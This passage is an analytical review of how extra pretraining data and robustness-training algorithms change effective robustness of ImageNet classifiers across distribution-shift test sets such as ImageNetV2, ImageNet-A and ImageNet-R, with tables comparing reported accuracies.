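| ResNeXt-101 32x8d, YFCC-100M | 81.6% | 70.8% | +0.7 | 71.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d, Instagram, teacher-student | 84.3% | 74.3% | +1.2 | 75.5% |
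| ResNeXt-101 32x8d, Instagram, hashtags | 82.7% | 72.2% | +1.6 | 73.8% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet only | 78.3% | 66.7% | +0.3 | 67.0% |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet-21k classes | 76.2% | 64.2% | +2.1 | 66.3% |

For the five ResNet-50s and ResNeXt-101s trained with outside data, the higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for between 69% and 81% of the gain on ImageNetV2, based on the line.

The last column is calculated from two groups' numbers, so it needs checking against measured accuracies. Recht and colleagues measured five of the same networks, and the calculation agrees with their results to within 0.4 percentage points. The calculated and measured accuracies are 67.0% and 67.0% for ResNet-152, 65.4% and 65.3% for DenseNet-161, 62.1% and 61.9% for VGG-19, 72.4% and 72.2% for NASNet-A, and 43.6% and 44.0% for AlexNet. Some disagreement is natural because Taori and colleagues used copies of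 the ImageNetV2 pictures saved with compression settings like ImageNet's. The measured results are also public in the code repository *imagenet testbed*. Its maintainers corrected errors in other test sets in 2021 but list no correction for ImageNetV2.

How much of the ResNet-50's gain counts as effective robustness depends on which ordinary ResNet-50 is the baseline. The testbed has seven ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues label standard and that score between 75% and 78% on ImageNet. Their ρ ranges from −0.77, for the one in the tables above, to +0.31. The Instagram student's advantage in ρ is 2.1 points over the model in the tables, 1.6 over the average of the seven, and 1.0 over the best. The YFCC-100M student's advantage over the same baselines is 1.3, 0.8 and 0.2 points. So the Instagram result holds for any of these baselines, but the YFCC-100M result for this architecture might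 be mostly due to a lucky choice of baseline.

### High ρ without higher accuracy

Taori and colleagues name the ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes first among the outliers, and its ρ of +2.09 is the largest of the 30. Yet it gets about 66.3% on ImageNetV2, slightly less than the 67.0% of a ResNet-152 trained on the usual 1,000 classes. That difference is within sampling error, since Recht and colleagues give a 95% interval of 66.1% to 67.9% for the 1,000-class network. On ImageNet, the network trained on more data is 2.1 points worse.

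This network has a high ρ because it loses accuracy on ImageNet but not nearly as much on ImageNetV2. This may be because, according to its source, it was designed to sort images into 11,000 classes, so it probably specialised less in ImageNet's 1,000 than its ordinary counterpart did.

BN-Inception, an early convolutional network, is a more extreme case. The version trained on the full ImageNet-21k has a ρ of +1.78, but its ImageNet accuracy is 65.2%, against 73.5% for the ordinary version. By the same calculation, it gets about 54% on ImageNetV2 and the ordinary version gets about 62%. The ordinary version has a ρ of +1.0 without any outside data, so less than half of the +1.78 can come from the larger dataset.

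The JFT-300M ResNet-101 shows the opposite pattern, with about two points of τ and no ρ. Taori and colleagues consider an intervention useful only if it improves both, and on ImageNetV2 the Instagram and YFCC-100M students improve both in all five architectures.

### Could effects this small be noise?

Taori and colleagues draw a 99.5% confidence interval around each ImageNetV2 accuracy. With 10,000 test images, the interval extends about 1.2 points either way at accuracies near 77%. The Instagram 32x32d network has a ρ of +1.54, so its interval lies entirely above the baseline. At Noisy Student's accuracy of about 81%, the interval extends 1.1 points, which equals its ρ, so the interval only just touches the baseline.

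These intervals probably overstate the uncertainty in ρ. Taori and colleagues tested every network on the same 10,000 images, so an unusually hard sample lowers the baseline too.

A better basis for comparison is the scatter of the standard models. The roughly 50 that score above 76% on ImageNet have a typical (root-mean-square) distance from the line of about 0.4 points. Most of the Instagram networks are three to four times that distance above the line, and Noisy Student is nearly three times. The YFCC-100M networks above 76% have a ρ between +0.30 and +0.73, which a standard model could almost reach by chance.

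Standard models below 76% ImageNet accuracy scatter more widely, and two of them reach +1.0. The YFCC-100M ResNet-18 has an ImageNet accuracy of 72.6%, so its +1.24 is weaker evidence than it looks.

The agreement between architectures is stronger evidence than any single ρ. If outside data had no effect, each row of the same-architecture table would be equally likely to have any of six orders, and the chance of all five rows matching the predicted order would be about 1 in 7,800. The true chance is higher, because the five students in each column learned from the same image collection and their errors on ImageNetV2 are likely to be related.

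For the same reason, the eleven Instagram networks are not eleven independent experiments. Two are adjusted copies of the 32x48d network, and five learned from the labels of a teacher that had trained on Instagram hashtags. All eleven depend on pictures from one website. If ImageNetV2 happened to contain unusually many pictures that suit Instagram-trained networks, all eleven would look robust. Different test sets could reveal this problem, but more networks of this kind would not.

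### Where the baseline runs out

Seven of the 30 networks are more accurate on ImageNet than any standard model in the testbed, so calculating their ρ requires extrapolating the baseline beyond the standard models. Noisy Student exceeds the best standard model by the largest margin, 3.6 points.

An error in the slope could easily shrink Noisy Student's gain, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. If the logit-space slope were 3% steeper and the line still passed through the same point at the ResNet-50's accuracy, Noisy Student's baseline would rise by about 0.4 points, which would reduce its ρ by a third. Reducing ρ to zero would require a slope of about 1.00 instead of 0.92. The three best standard EfficientNets, which now lie slightly above the line, would then lie between 0.5 and 0.7 points below it.

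The choice of scale works in the other direction, since the raw-percentage line of Recht and colleagues would put Noisy Student's ρ near +3.

A few networks trained without outside data help estimate where the baseline should be above 84%. EfficientNets trained on ImageNet with added adversarial examples score between 84.3% and 85.4% and have a ρ of +0.5 to +0.75. Either that training method makes them a little more robust or the baseline is a little too low in that range. If the baseline is too low, the gains of the most accurate Instagram networks would shrink by a similar amount, to around half a point or a point.

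The two adjusted Instagram networks, at 86.3% and 86.4%, have a lower ρ than the 32x48d network they came from (about +0.96 against +1.26). The adjustment, which tunes a trained network to the image resolution used in testing, may explain this without any bend in the line. It also lowered ρ in networks trained only on ImageNet, from +0.21 to zero for PNASNet and from −0.02 to −0.67 for a ResNet-50. It still raised the Instagram network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by about 0.8 points.

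### How much of the gap closed

Taori and colleagues give Noisy Student as the best case. It loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to lose 8.6, so training on 300 million extra images closed about an eighth of the expected gap. The Instagram 32x32d network closed a slightly larger share, about 16%, but it started from a wider gap and still loses 8.2 points.

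Higher ImageNet accuracy narrows the gap more than effective robustness does. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses 12.8 points on ImageNetV2, 5.3 more than Noisy Student. About 3.4 of those 5.3 points come from Noisy Student's higher ImageNet accuracy and 1.9 from its higher effective robustness (ρ).

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), two human labellers were only 0.9 and 0.7 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original images. Even when the study accepted several correct labels per image, which is fairer than ImageNet's single labels, every network it tested lost between 5 and 8 points. A gain of one or two points is therefore modest compared with that loss.

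Later networks narrowed the gap further. One from 2022 is a "model soup", a network whose weights are the average of several fine-tuned networks' weights. A soup built from a large vision transformer (ViT-G/14) reached 90.94% on ImageNet, according to OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet*, a third-party list of published results. It reached 84.22% on ImageNetV2, according to the companion list, OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet V2*, a drop of 6.7 points. The 2021 fit predicts 83.7% on ImageNetV2 for a network with that ImageNet accuracy, so the soup's ρ would be about +0.5. A second soup, built from an image-text model called BASIC-L, has an estimated ρ of about +0.8. Both estimates depend on extending the line six points past the best standard model in the 2020 testbed, so even their sign is uncertain.

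## Were the gains larger on other natural test sets?

The gains were much larger on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where extra data can add tens of points. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the other two contain paintings, toys, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. On ObjectNet and the video frames, the gains are closer to those on ImageNetV2. The large gains are harder to interpret because much of their size comes from how researchers built the test sets or from what the outside data contained.

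ImageNetV2 is the only test set for which Taori and colleagues list ρ for every network. For the others they give scatter plots and a few values, so most of the numbers here are accuracies that other groups measured.

### ObjectNet and the video frames

Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on ObjectNet as on ImageNetV2. Among the more accurate networks, most of those above the line had extra training data, though not all networks with extra data were above it. Among the ResNet-50 variants they compared, only those trained on more data had consistently positive ρ and τ on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and the two sets of anchor frames, and the effect was small.

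Big Transfer reports a much more striking result on ObjectNet, where BiT-L, the version pretrained on JFT-300M, reaches 80.0% top-5 accuracy, almost 25 points above the previous best. Accuracy rose with both network size and the amount of pretraining data, and both were needed to beat earlier results. But the gain is in raw accuracy, with no adjustment for the line. BiT-L is far more accurate on ImageNet than the networks it overtook, so some of the gain would have come without any effective robustness.

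A later model gives a cleaner comparison. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They used 200 million images from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Their model gets 62.1% on ImageNet and 44.8% on ObjectNet, while a ResNet-101 trained only on ImageNet gets 77.2% and 36.6%. The web-trained model is 8 points better on ObjectNet despite being 15 points worse on ImageNet. Unlike the 2020 networks, it was not fine-tuned on ImageNet, and fine-tuning usually shrinks such an advantage.

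The video frames are a weaker test because both sets are small and their categories are coarser, with 30 groups of ImageNet classes in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 24 in YTBB-Robust. At an accuracy of 75%, a 99.5% confidence interval extends about 3.7 points either way on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and more than two points on the larger YTBB-Robust, so a gain of the size seen on ImageNetV2 would be hard to detect. Taori and colleagues again found that the networks with extra data were the main high-accuracy outliers on the anchor frames. On the harder consistency test, which counts the worst frame near each anchor, Noisy Student's EfficientNet-L2 has a ρ of +2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +7.4 on YTBB-Robust. It is the only network with extra data that combines high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on that test.

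### ImageNet-A and its bend

In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) used ImageNet-A to test the four public networks pretrained on Instagram. The narrowest reached 45.4% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for a network with the same architecture trained only on ImageNet. The widest reached 61.0%. Xie and colleagues later reported 83.7% for Noisy Student.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
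|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 76.1% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 77.6% | 11.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | ImageNet only | 79.3% | 10.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 82.2% | 45.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x16d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 84.2% | 53.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x32d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 85.1% | 58.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 85.4% | 61.0% |
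| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet only | 85.5% | 49.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet and JFT-300M (Noisy Student) | 88.4% | 83.7% |

The ResNet-50 rows come from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020). The 32x8d Instagram network gets 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet in Orhan's measurements and 82.7% in the 2020 testbed.

The filtering of ImageNet-A magnifies differences between networks, which helps explain why these gains are so much larger than the one or two points on ImageNetV2. Suppose a ResNet-50 correctly classifies 760 of 1,000 photographs, and a researcher keeps only the 240 it got wrong. A better network that gets the same 760 right and 60 more leads by six points on the full collection. On the filtered set it scores 25% (60 of 240), while the ResNet-50 scores zero. A weaker network whose correct answers all fall among the 760 also scores zero, whether it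 got 700 right or 600.

Real networks don't nest this neatly, but the example reproduces the bend in the ImageNet-A baseline. The baseline stays near chance up to the ResNet-50's accuracy and then rises at least eight points for each point on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues attribute most of this "knee" to the filtering. They cite a similar case in language, where the best model scored 59% on Swag, a filtered test of common-sense inference, when the test came out, and a new model, BERT, reached 86% two months later.

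The 32x8d Instagram network is 2.9 points better on ImageNet than its ordinary counterpart. At the rate of eight points on ImageNet-A per point on ImageNet, that improvement would account for roughly 23 of the 35 points it gains on ImageNet-A, leaving 12 unexplained. Noisy Student is also 2.9 points better on ImageNet than the same EfficientNet-L2 without JFT-300M, and the same subtraction leaves 11 of its 34 points unexplained.

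Two rows of the table can be compared without using the rate. The largest Instagram network and the ImageNet-only EfficientNet-L2 are within 0.1 points on ImageNet, but the Instagram network is 11 points better on ImageNet-A. The close agreement with the rate-based estimate is partly luck, since the rate is only a lower bound and Taori and colleagues measured it on ImageNet-A's 200 classes rather than all 1,000.

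So extra data probably does give effective robustness on ImageNet-A, of around 11 points for the best networks. But a standard network gains eight points on ImageNet-A for each point of ImageNet accuracy, so it could make up those 11 points by gaining about 1.4 points on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, the same Instagram network's ρ of +1.26 is equivalent to about one point of ImageNet accuracy, so the two gains are of similar size when measured this way.

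Pretraining on ImageNet-21k gives no sign of effective robustness on ImageNet-A. It raised the ResNet-50's accuracy there by 9 points, less than the gain of about 12 points predicted from its 1.5-point improvement on ImageNet.

Orhan also found that the Instagram networks' confidence on ImageNet-A is much closer to their actual accuracy. For the largest network, the typical gap between the two falls from 54.5 points to 17.6. The networks make fewer mistakes on artificially corrupted images. They also seemed to resist adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the pixels to fool the network, but most of this resistance disappeared when the attack ran for more steps. The 32x8d network kept 34.4% accuracy against a 10-step attack and 0.1% against a 50-step attack.

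### Renditions

The largest gains in the whole testbed are on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues report a ρ of up to +29.1 points for networks with extra data. The networks far above the line are the ResNets and ResNeXts trained with Instagram images, along with Noisy Student. Networks trained with YFCC-100M or the full ImageNet-21k have a ρ close to zero or below it. (Some robustness algorithms also raised ρ substantially on ImageNet-R, though not as far.)

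Hendrycks and colleagues, who built ImageNet-R, found the same split. The table gives error rates (the share of images a network gets wrong) on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet images from the same 200 classes.

| Network | Training data | Error, ImageNet | Error, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 7.0% | 62.8% |
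| ResNet-152 | ImageNet only | 6.8% | 58.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | ImageNet only | 6.2% | 57.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | Instagram, then ImageNet | 4.1% | 24.2% |

Instagram pretraining cut the ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R by 33.3 points, from 57.5% to 24.2%. The paper's text gives the improvement as 37.5%, which doesn't match its own figures. ImageNet-21k pretraining cut the ResNet-50's error by 1.1 points. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152, with no extra data, cut error by 5.2 points.

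These error rates allow a rough estimate of ρ. A line in logit space through the ordinary ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 comes within about a point and a half of the ordinary ResNet-152. For a network with 4.1% error on the ImageNet images, the line predicts about 54% accuracy on ImageNet-R. The Instagram network gets 75.8%, 22 points more. The ImageNet-21k network is about two points below the line.

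The gain on ImageNet-R, unlike the one on ImageNet-A, doesn't shrink when converted into ImageNet accuracy. Based on the same line, an ordinary network would have to cut its ImageNet error on these classes from 4.1% to about 1.6% to match the Instagram network on ImageNet-R.

Taori and colleagues found similar results on ImageNet-Sketch, with the same networks ranking highest. This is only partly independent confirmation, since ImageNet-R includes most of ImageNet-Sketch's line drawings for the classes they share.

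The YFCC-100M result is a little surprising, because YFCC-100M consists of Flickr uploads and most of ImageNet-R also comes from Flickr, so YFCC-100M must contain renditions. But the YFCC students in the testbed trained only on the images that a teacher network ranked highest for each class, and a teacher that learned mostly from photographs probably ranks photographs first. This can't fully explain the result, because Noisy Student also used an ImageNet classifier to choose its images and still did very well. Its filter was much looser, however, with up to 130,000 images per class compared with 16,000 for the YFCC students.

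### Are renditions a shift for these networks?

Both groups object that ImageNet-R may not be a real distribution shift for networks pretrained on Instagram. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", so a painting of a lighthouse is unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet. Facebook made no such rule for the Instagram images. Hendrycks and colleagues note that artistic renditions are common on Instagram and conclude that they can't tell whether the shift is real without seeing the training images. Since ImageNet-21k hardly helped, they count pretraining as ineffective on ImageNet-R.

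Taori and colleagues asked the researchers who trained the Instagram networks for more information about the images. In the meantime, they treated the result as the gain on renditions from training on a huge social media collection that contains somewhere between almost no renditions and many. The collection seems closer to containing many, because #fineart is the most frequent entry in Mahajan and colleagues' longest list of hashtags, although the public networks used the shorter list.

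Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture, which line drawings lack. Orhan tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counted how often they went by shape. The ordinary ResNeXt-101 did so 25.9% of the time and the same network with Instagram pretraining 39.1%, compared with 95.9% for people. A network that relies more on shape should do better on drawings. But it may have learned to rely on shape by seeing many drawings in training, so this result doesn't settle the question.

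### What happens without the similar images

Facebook's images are private, so outsiders have tested the objection on LAION instead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues began in 2023 with near-duplicates, counting how many test images have an almost identical copy in LAION-400M. They then asked how much accuracy depends on training images that are merely similar. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Measure how alike two images are by comparing the numerical representations that a CLIP model gives them.
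2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that one.
4. Train a new CLIP model on what is left, together with ImageNet's own training images.

After this, the training data is no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

| Test set | Test images | With a near-duplicate in ImageNet | With a near-duplicate in LAION-400M | LAION images deleted | Accuracy before and after |
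|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 | 8.3 million | 50.2% → 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 | 5.7 million | 72.9% → 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 | 0.14 million | 23.3% → 23.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 | 0.27 million | 59.7% → 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 million | 44.0% → 43.7% |

Accuracy fell noticeably on the two rendition sets and hardly at all on the others. Even on ImageNet-Sketch, most of the advantage remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' model, trained on the pruned data, got 44.8% there, and they estimate that a network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would get roughly 14%. The deleted images therefore account for about five points of the original model's 36-point advantage.

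This rules out near-copies as the main cause, but the procedure doesn't remove renditions in general. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, the procedure deletes similar sketches of dogs and leaves sketches of cats and cars. The researchers acknowledged this and wanted to test a model that had seen no sketches at all, but they thought the boundaries of that category were too unclear.

A year later, an overlapping team tried it anyway in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They hand-labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test-set images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting images with fine, realistic texture as photographs and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They then trained classifiers to sort the 200 million LAION images, with thresholds strict enough that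 about 98% of the images selected for each category belonged there.

By this strict count, at least 7.9% of the LAION images (about 16 million) are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. With looser thresholds, the shares are 13.9% and 1.2%. After all the deletions, at least 6.4% of the data from the 2023 experiment was still renditions.

The team then trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of 57 million images. It tested them on five sets of photographs, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

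| Training images (57 million) | Average accuracy, photographs | Average accuracy, renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random LAION images | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. The gap on renditions widened when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed stray photographs from the rendition tests and stray renditions from the photograph tests. Accuracy was then 17.8% without renditions in training and 39.6% with them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone did not close the gap. They conclude that a CLIP model trained on one kind of image generalises to the other about as poorly as ImageNet-trained models do.

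Together, the two experiments suggest that a model needs to have seen renditions to do well on them, but those renditions needn't show the same objects as the test images. Photographs also help, since models that had seen more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

This evidence is indirect for the Instagram and JFT-300M networks. CLIP learns from captions rather than hashtags or a teacher's labels, and the LAION models were not fine-tuned on ImageNet. LAION's mixture of photographs and renditions may also differ from Instagram's. Still, renditions in the training data probably produced most of the +29.1 on ImageNet-R. A network trained on many drawings is more useful for recognising drawings, but its score doesn't show that it can handle a style absent from its training data.

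The objection is much weaker for the sets of photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared effective robustness on the average of ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and the model trained only on photographs did about as well as the one trained on random LAION images. Near-duplicates can't explain that result either, because these three sets have very few, and ObjectNet, whose photographs crowd workers took for the test itself, has none.

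## How did extra data compare with robustness algorithms?

Taori and colleagues tested 86 networks meant to gain robustness from changes to the training procedure or architecture, without outside images. As a group, these networks did worse than the ones with extra data, but the gap is narrower than the headline finding suggests. One algorithm, DeepAugment, raised a ResNet-50's effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2 about as much as self-training on Flickr images did, and algorithms beat extra data on a few other test sets.

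### The algorithms

- Adversarial training: the network learns from images that an algorithm has altered slightly, pixel by pixel, to fool it.
- AdvProp: the network learns from ordinary and adversarial images together, with separate normalisation statistics for each kind.
- AugMix: the training program applies random chains of simple edits to an image, such as shifting it or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results.
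- DeepAugment: each image passes through a network built to compress or enlarge pictures, but with its weights and internal signals randomly scrambled, so that the output is distorted but still recognisable.
- Mixup: the program blends two training images, and their labels, in the same proportion.
- CutMix: the program pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and splits the label by area.
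- Stylised training: a style-transfer network repaints the training images in the manner of artworks, which makes texture a poor clue to the class.
- Training on corruptions: the program adds noise, blur, fog or similar damage to each image, at random severity.
- Anti-aliasing: the network smooths its internal maps before shrinking them, so that moving the picture by a pixel changes the output less.

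### Comparing the same architecture on ImageNetV2

Compared with the testbed's EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment alone, AdvProp raises ρ by an average of about 0.14 points over B1 to B7. It adds 0.26 points for B5, 0.61 for B6 and 0.34 for B7, but lowers ρ for B1 and B2. AutoAugment is a set of image edits chosen by an automated search, and the AdvProp networks use it too. Without this comparison, the AdvProp networks look best, and the four largest, B5 to B8, have a ρ between +0.51 and +0.75, about half to two-thirds of Noisy Student's +1.11.

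AutoAugment itself made a bigger difference, raising ρ by about 0.45 points on average over plain EfficientNets B1 to B5. Taori and colleagues count it as standard training, so networks trained with it helped set the baseline for the other algorithms.

Most of the models that use the other algorithms are variants of the ResNet-50. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a ρ of −0.77, so a variant can be more robust than it and still lie below the line. The table therefore gives both ρ and its change from the ordinary ResNet-50. The ImageNetV2 accuracies are calculated from ImageNet accuracy and ρ, as in the earlier tables.

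| ResNet-50 variant | ImageNet | ρ | Change in ρ | ImageNetV2 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | −0.77 | – | 63.3% | – |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | +0.73 | +1.50 | 65.5% | +2.1 |
| Stylised and ordinary images, then ImageNet | 76.7% | −0.04 | +0.73 | 64.8% | +1.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | −0.08 | +0.69 | 63.7% | +0.3 |
| Anti-aliasing (best of three versions) | 76.8% | −0.12 | +0.65 | 64.8% | +1.5 |
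| AugMix | 77.5% | −0.53 | +0.24 | 65.2% | +1.9 |
| Mixup | 77.5% | −0.54 | +0.23 | 65.2% | +1.8 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | −1.10 | −0.33 | 66.0% | +2.6 |
| Training on Gaussian noise | 73.0% | +0.21 | +0.98 | 60.7% | −2.6 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | +0.53 | +1.30 | 50.0% | −13.4 |
| YFCC-100M, teacher-student | 79.2% | +0.52 | +1.29 | 68.3% | +5.0 |
| Instagram, teacher-student | 81.2% | +1.35 | +2.12 | 71.6% | +8.3 |

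DeepAugment's change of +1.50 is slightly larger than the +1.29 from YFCC-100M, though it used no outside images to train the classifier. It also improves relative robustness (τ). So the claim that only extra data helped is too strong for this architecture.

This one network is limited evidence. Against the average of the seven standard ResNet-50s, DeepAugment's advantage shrinks to about 1.0 points and that of YFCC-100M to 0.8. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment removed about half of the gain. On a larger network, the ResNeXt-101 32x8d, DeepAugment with AugMix raised ρ by 0.6 points, while YFCC-100M raised it by 1.1 and Instagram hashtags by 1.9. Taori and colleagues write that DeepAugment gives no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. For ImageNetV2, this fits the two versions combined with AugMix (−0.08 and +0.25) better than DeepAugment alone.

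Results from a single architecture can be misleading, as with anti-aliasing. The testbed has 27 anti-aliased networks, three for each of nine architectures, and their average change in ρ is almost exactly zero. Yet all three anti-aliased ResNet-50s beat the ordinary one, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, while the ResNet-18 versions lost 0.8 points on average. The YFCC-100M and Instagram students, by contrast, gained in all five architectures.

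CutMix is the clearest case of higher accuracy without robustness. It has the largest τ and the lowest ρ of any algorithm in the table. The same thing happened with a ResNet-101, where CutMix lowered ρ by 0.4 points. If accuracy on ImageNetV2 is the only goal, CutMix is still a better choice than DeepAugment.

Some algorithms gain ρ by losing accuracy. Two ResNet-50s adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255 and 8/255 lost about 14 and 28 points of ImageNet accuracy, respectively. All fourteen ResNet-50s trained on corrupted images are less accurate on ImageNet than the baseline that Taori and colleagues trained in the same way. Four of the fourteen have a ρ above one point, but their ImageNet accuracies range from 31.9% to 68.5%.

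### Where algorithms won

Hendrycks and colleagues compared Instagram pretraining with their own method, DeepAugment with AugMix, on the same ResNeXt-101 32x8d. The table adds the ρ values from the 2020 testbed. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet validation images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. It is scored by mean corruption error, where AlexNet gets 100 and lower is better.

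| Test | ImageNet only | DeepAugment with AugMix | Instagram hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 79.3% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| ImageNetV2, ρ | −0.34 | +0.25 | +1.59 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 10.2% | 11.5% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 42.5% | 52.1% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | 66.7 | 44.5 | 51.7 |

On ImageNet-C, training on distorted copies of ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix helps more than training on 940 million extra images. The distortions used in training differ from those in the test, but both are artificial.

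To check whether such gains carry over to real photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry pictures from Flickr. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 58.7% of them wrong. ImageNet-21k pretraining reduced this to 54.8%, DeepAugment to 54.2%, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix to 51.7%. The combined method has slightly lower ImageNet accuracy than the ordinary network, so higher general accuracy can't explain its gain. With only 1,000 images, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, and the combined method's lead over ImageNet-21k pretraining is about that size.

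ImageNet-R is the natural test set where algorithms helped most. DeepAugment with AugMix has a ρ of +11.2 on a ResNeXt-101 and +10.2 on a ResNet-50. An AdvProp network has a ρ of +7.5 and reaches 57.8% accuracy, the highest of any network without extra data. Networks that combine adversarial training with feature denoising, which adds blocks that filter noise out of the internal signals, reach a ρ of up to +22.7. The network with that result also has a τ of +5.7 points, but the three adversarially trained networks from the same group score 62% to 68% on ImageNet.

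Instagram pretraining still gains more, up to +29.1, but its images probably include many paintings and drawings. DeepAugment's gain of +11.2 comes from ImageNet's photographs, so it is more convincing evidence that a network can cope with a style it has hardly seen. ImageNet-21k pretraining, the more controlled form of extra data, cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by 1.1 points, while DeepAugment with AugMix cut it by 10.7.

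Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet networks' reliance on texture, since augmentations that scramble texture push a network to use other cues. Adversarial training doesn't always have the same effect. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified 68.6% of ImageNet-R images, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Some corruption-trained ResNet-50s also did well on the YouTube frames of YTBB-Robust:

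| Training images | ρ on the YouTube anchor frames | τ on the YouTube anchor frames | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | +6.9 | +1.8 | +0.49 |
| Pixelated | +5.4 | +2.0 | +1.17 |
| JPEG-compressed | +5.4 | +6.3 | −0.21 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | +4.8 | +5.0 | +0.05 |
| Gaussian noise | +3.6 | +4.0 | +0.21 |

A gain of six points from JPEG compression is large for a natural test set, and Taori and colleagues do not settle on a reason for it. Compressed video contains artefacts like those of JPEG, so the training may have happened to match the test. The baseline also fits poorly on YTBB-Robust, which is another reason to treat the gain with caution.

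### Why the wins do not add up

Most of the algorithms' successes do not carry over to other test sets. Training on JPEG-compressed images adds more than six points on YouTube frames, but the network lies below the line on ImageNetV2 and loses 2.5 points of ImageNet accuracy. Among networks that keep normal accuracy, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has the highest ρ on corrupted images, +14.2, but its ρ on ImageNetV2 is −0.08.

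Across all the non-standard networks, Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. The correlation was as high as 0.56 for one corruption, a change in brightness. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had almost the same ρ as its baseline (−0.28 against −0.36), so the correlation does not show that such training raises ρ. The link was stronger for renditions, with a correlation of 0.76 between ρ on corruptions and ρ on ImageNet-R among the networks with robustness interventions.

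Adversarial training has a similar problem on video. On the worst-frame consistency test, adversarially trained networks average a ρ of +6.7 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as adversarial images do from their originals. But the ResNet-50s' average τ is −8.5 and −0.7, respectively. An ordinary network starts with higher accuracy and still gets more of the worst frames right on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

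Hendrycks and colleagues also built two tests that vary something other than texture, and the algorithms helped little on either. In one, networks learned to recognise types of business from Google Street View images of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. On shopfronts in France, the ordinary ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. With AugMix it was 55.4%, and with DeepAugment and stylised training it was over 59%. In the other test, which varies the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes, every method's gain on shifted images mostly followed its gain on familiar ones. ImageNet-21k pretraining gave the best average score, but also the best score without any shift.

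Extra data doesn't help consistently either, as the ImageNetV2 results of Big Transfer's ImageNet-21k networks show. The Instagram networks were more consistent, beating their ordinary counterparts on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. No algorithm in either study improved on all four by a comparable margin.

### Noisy Student as a mixed case

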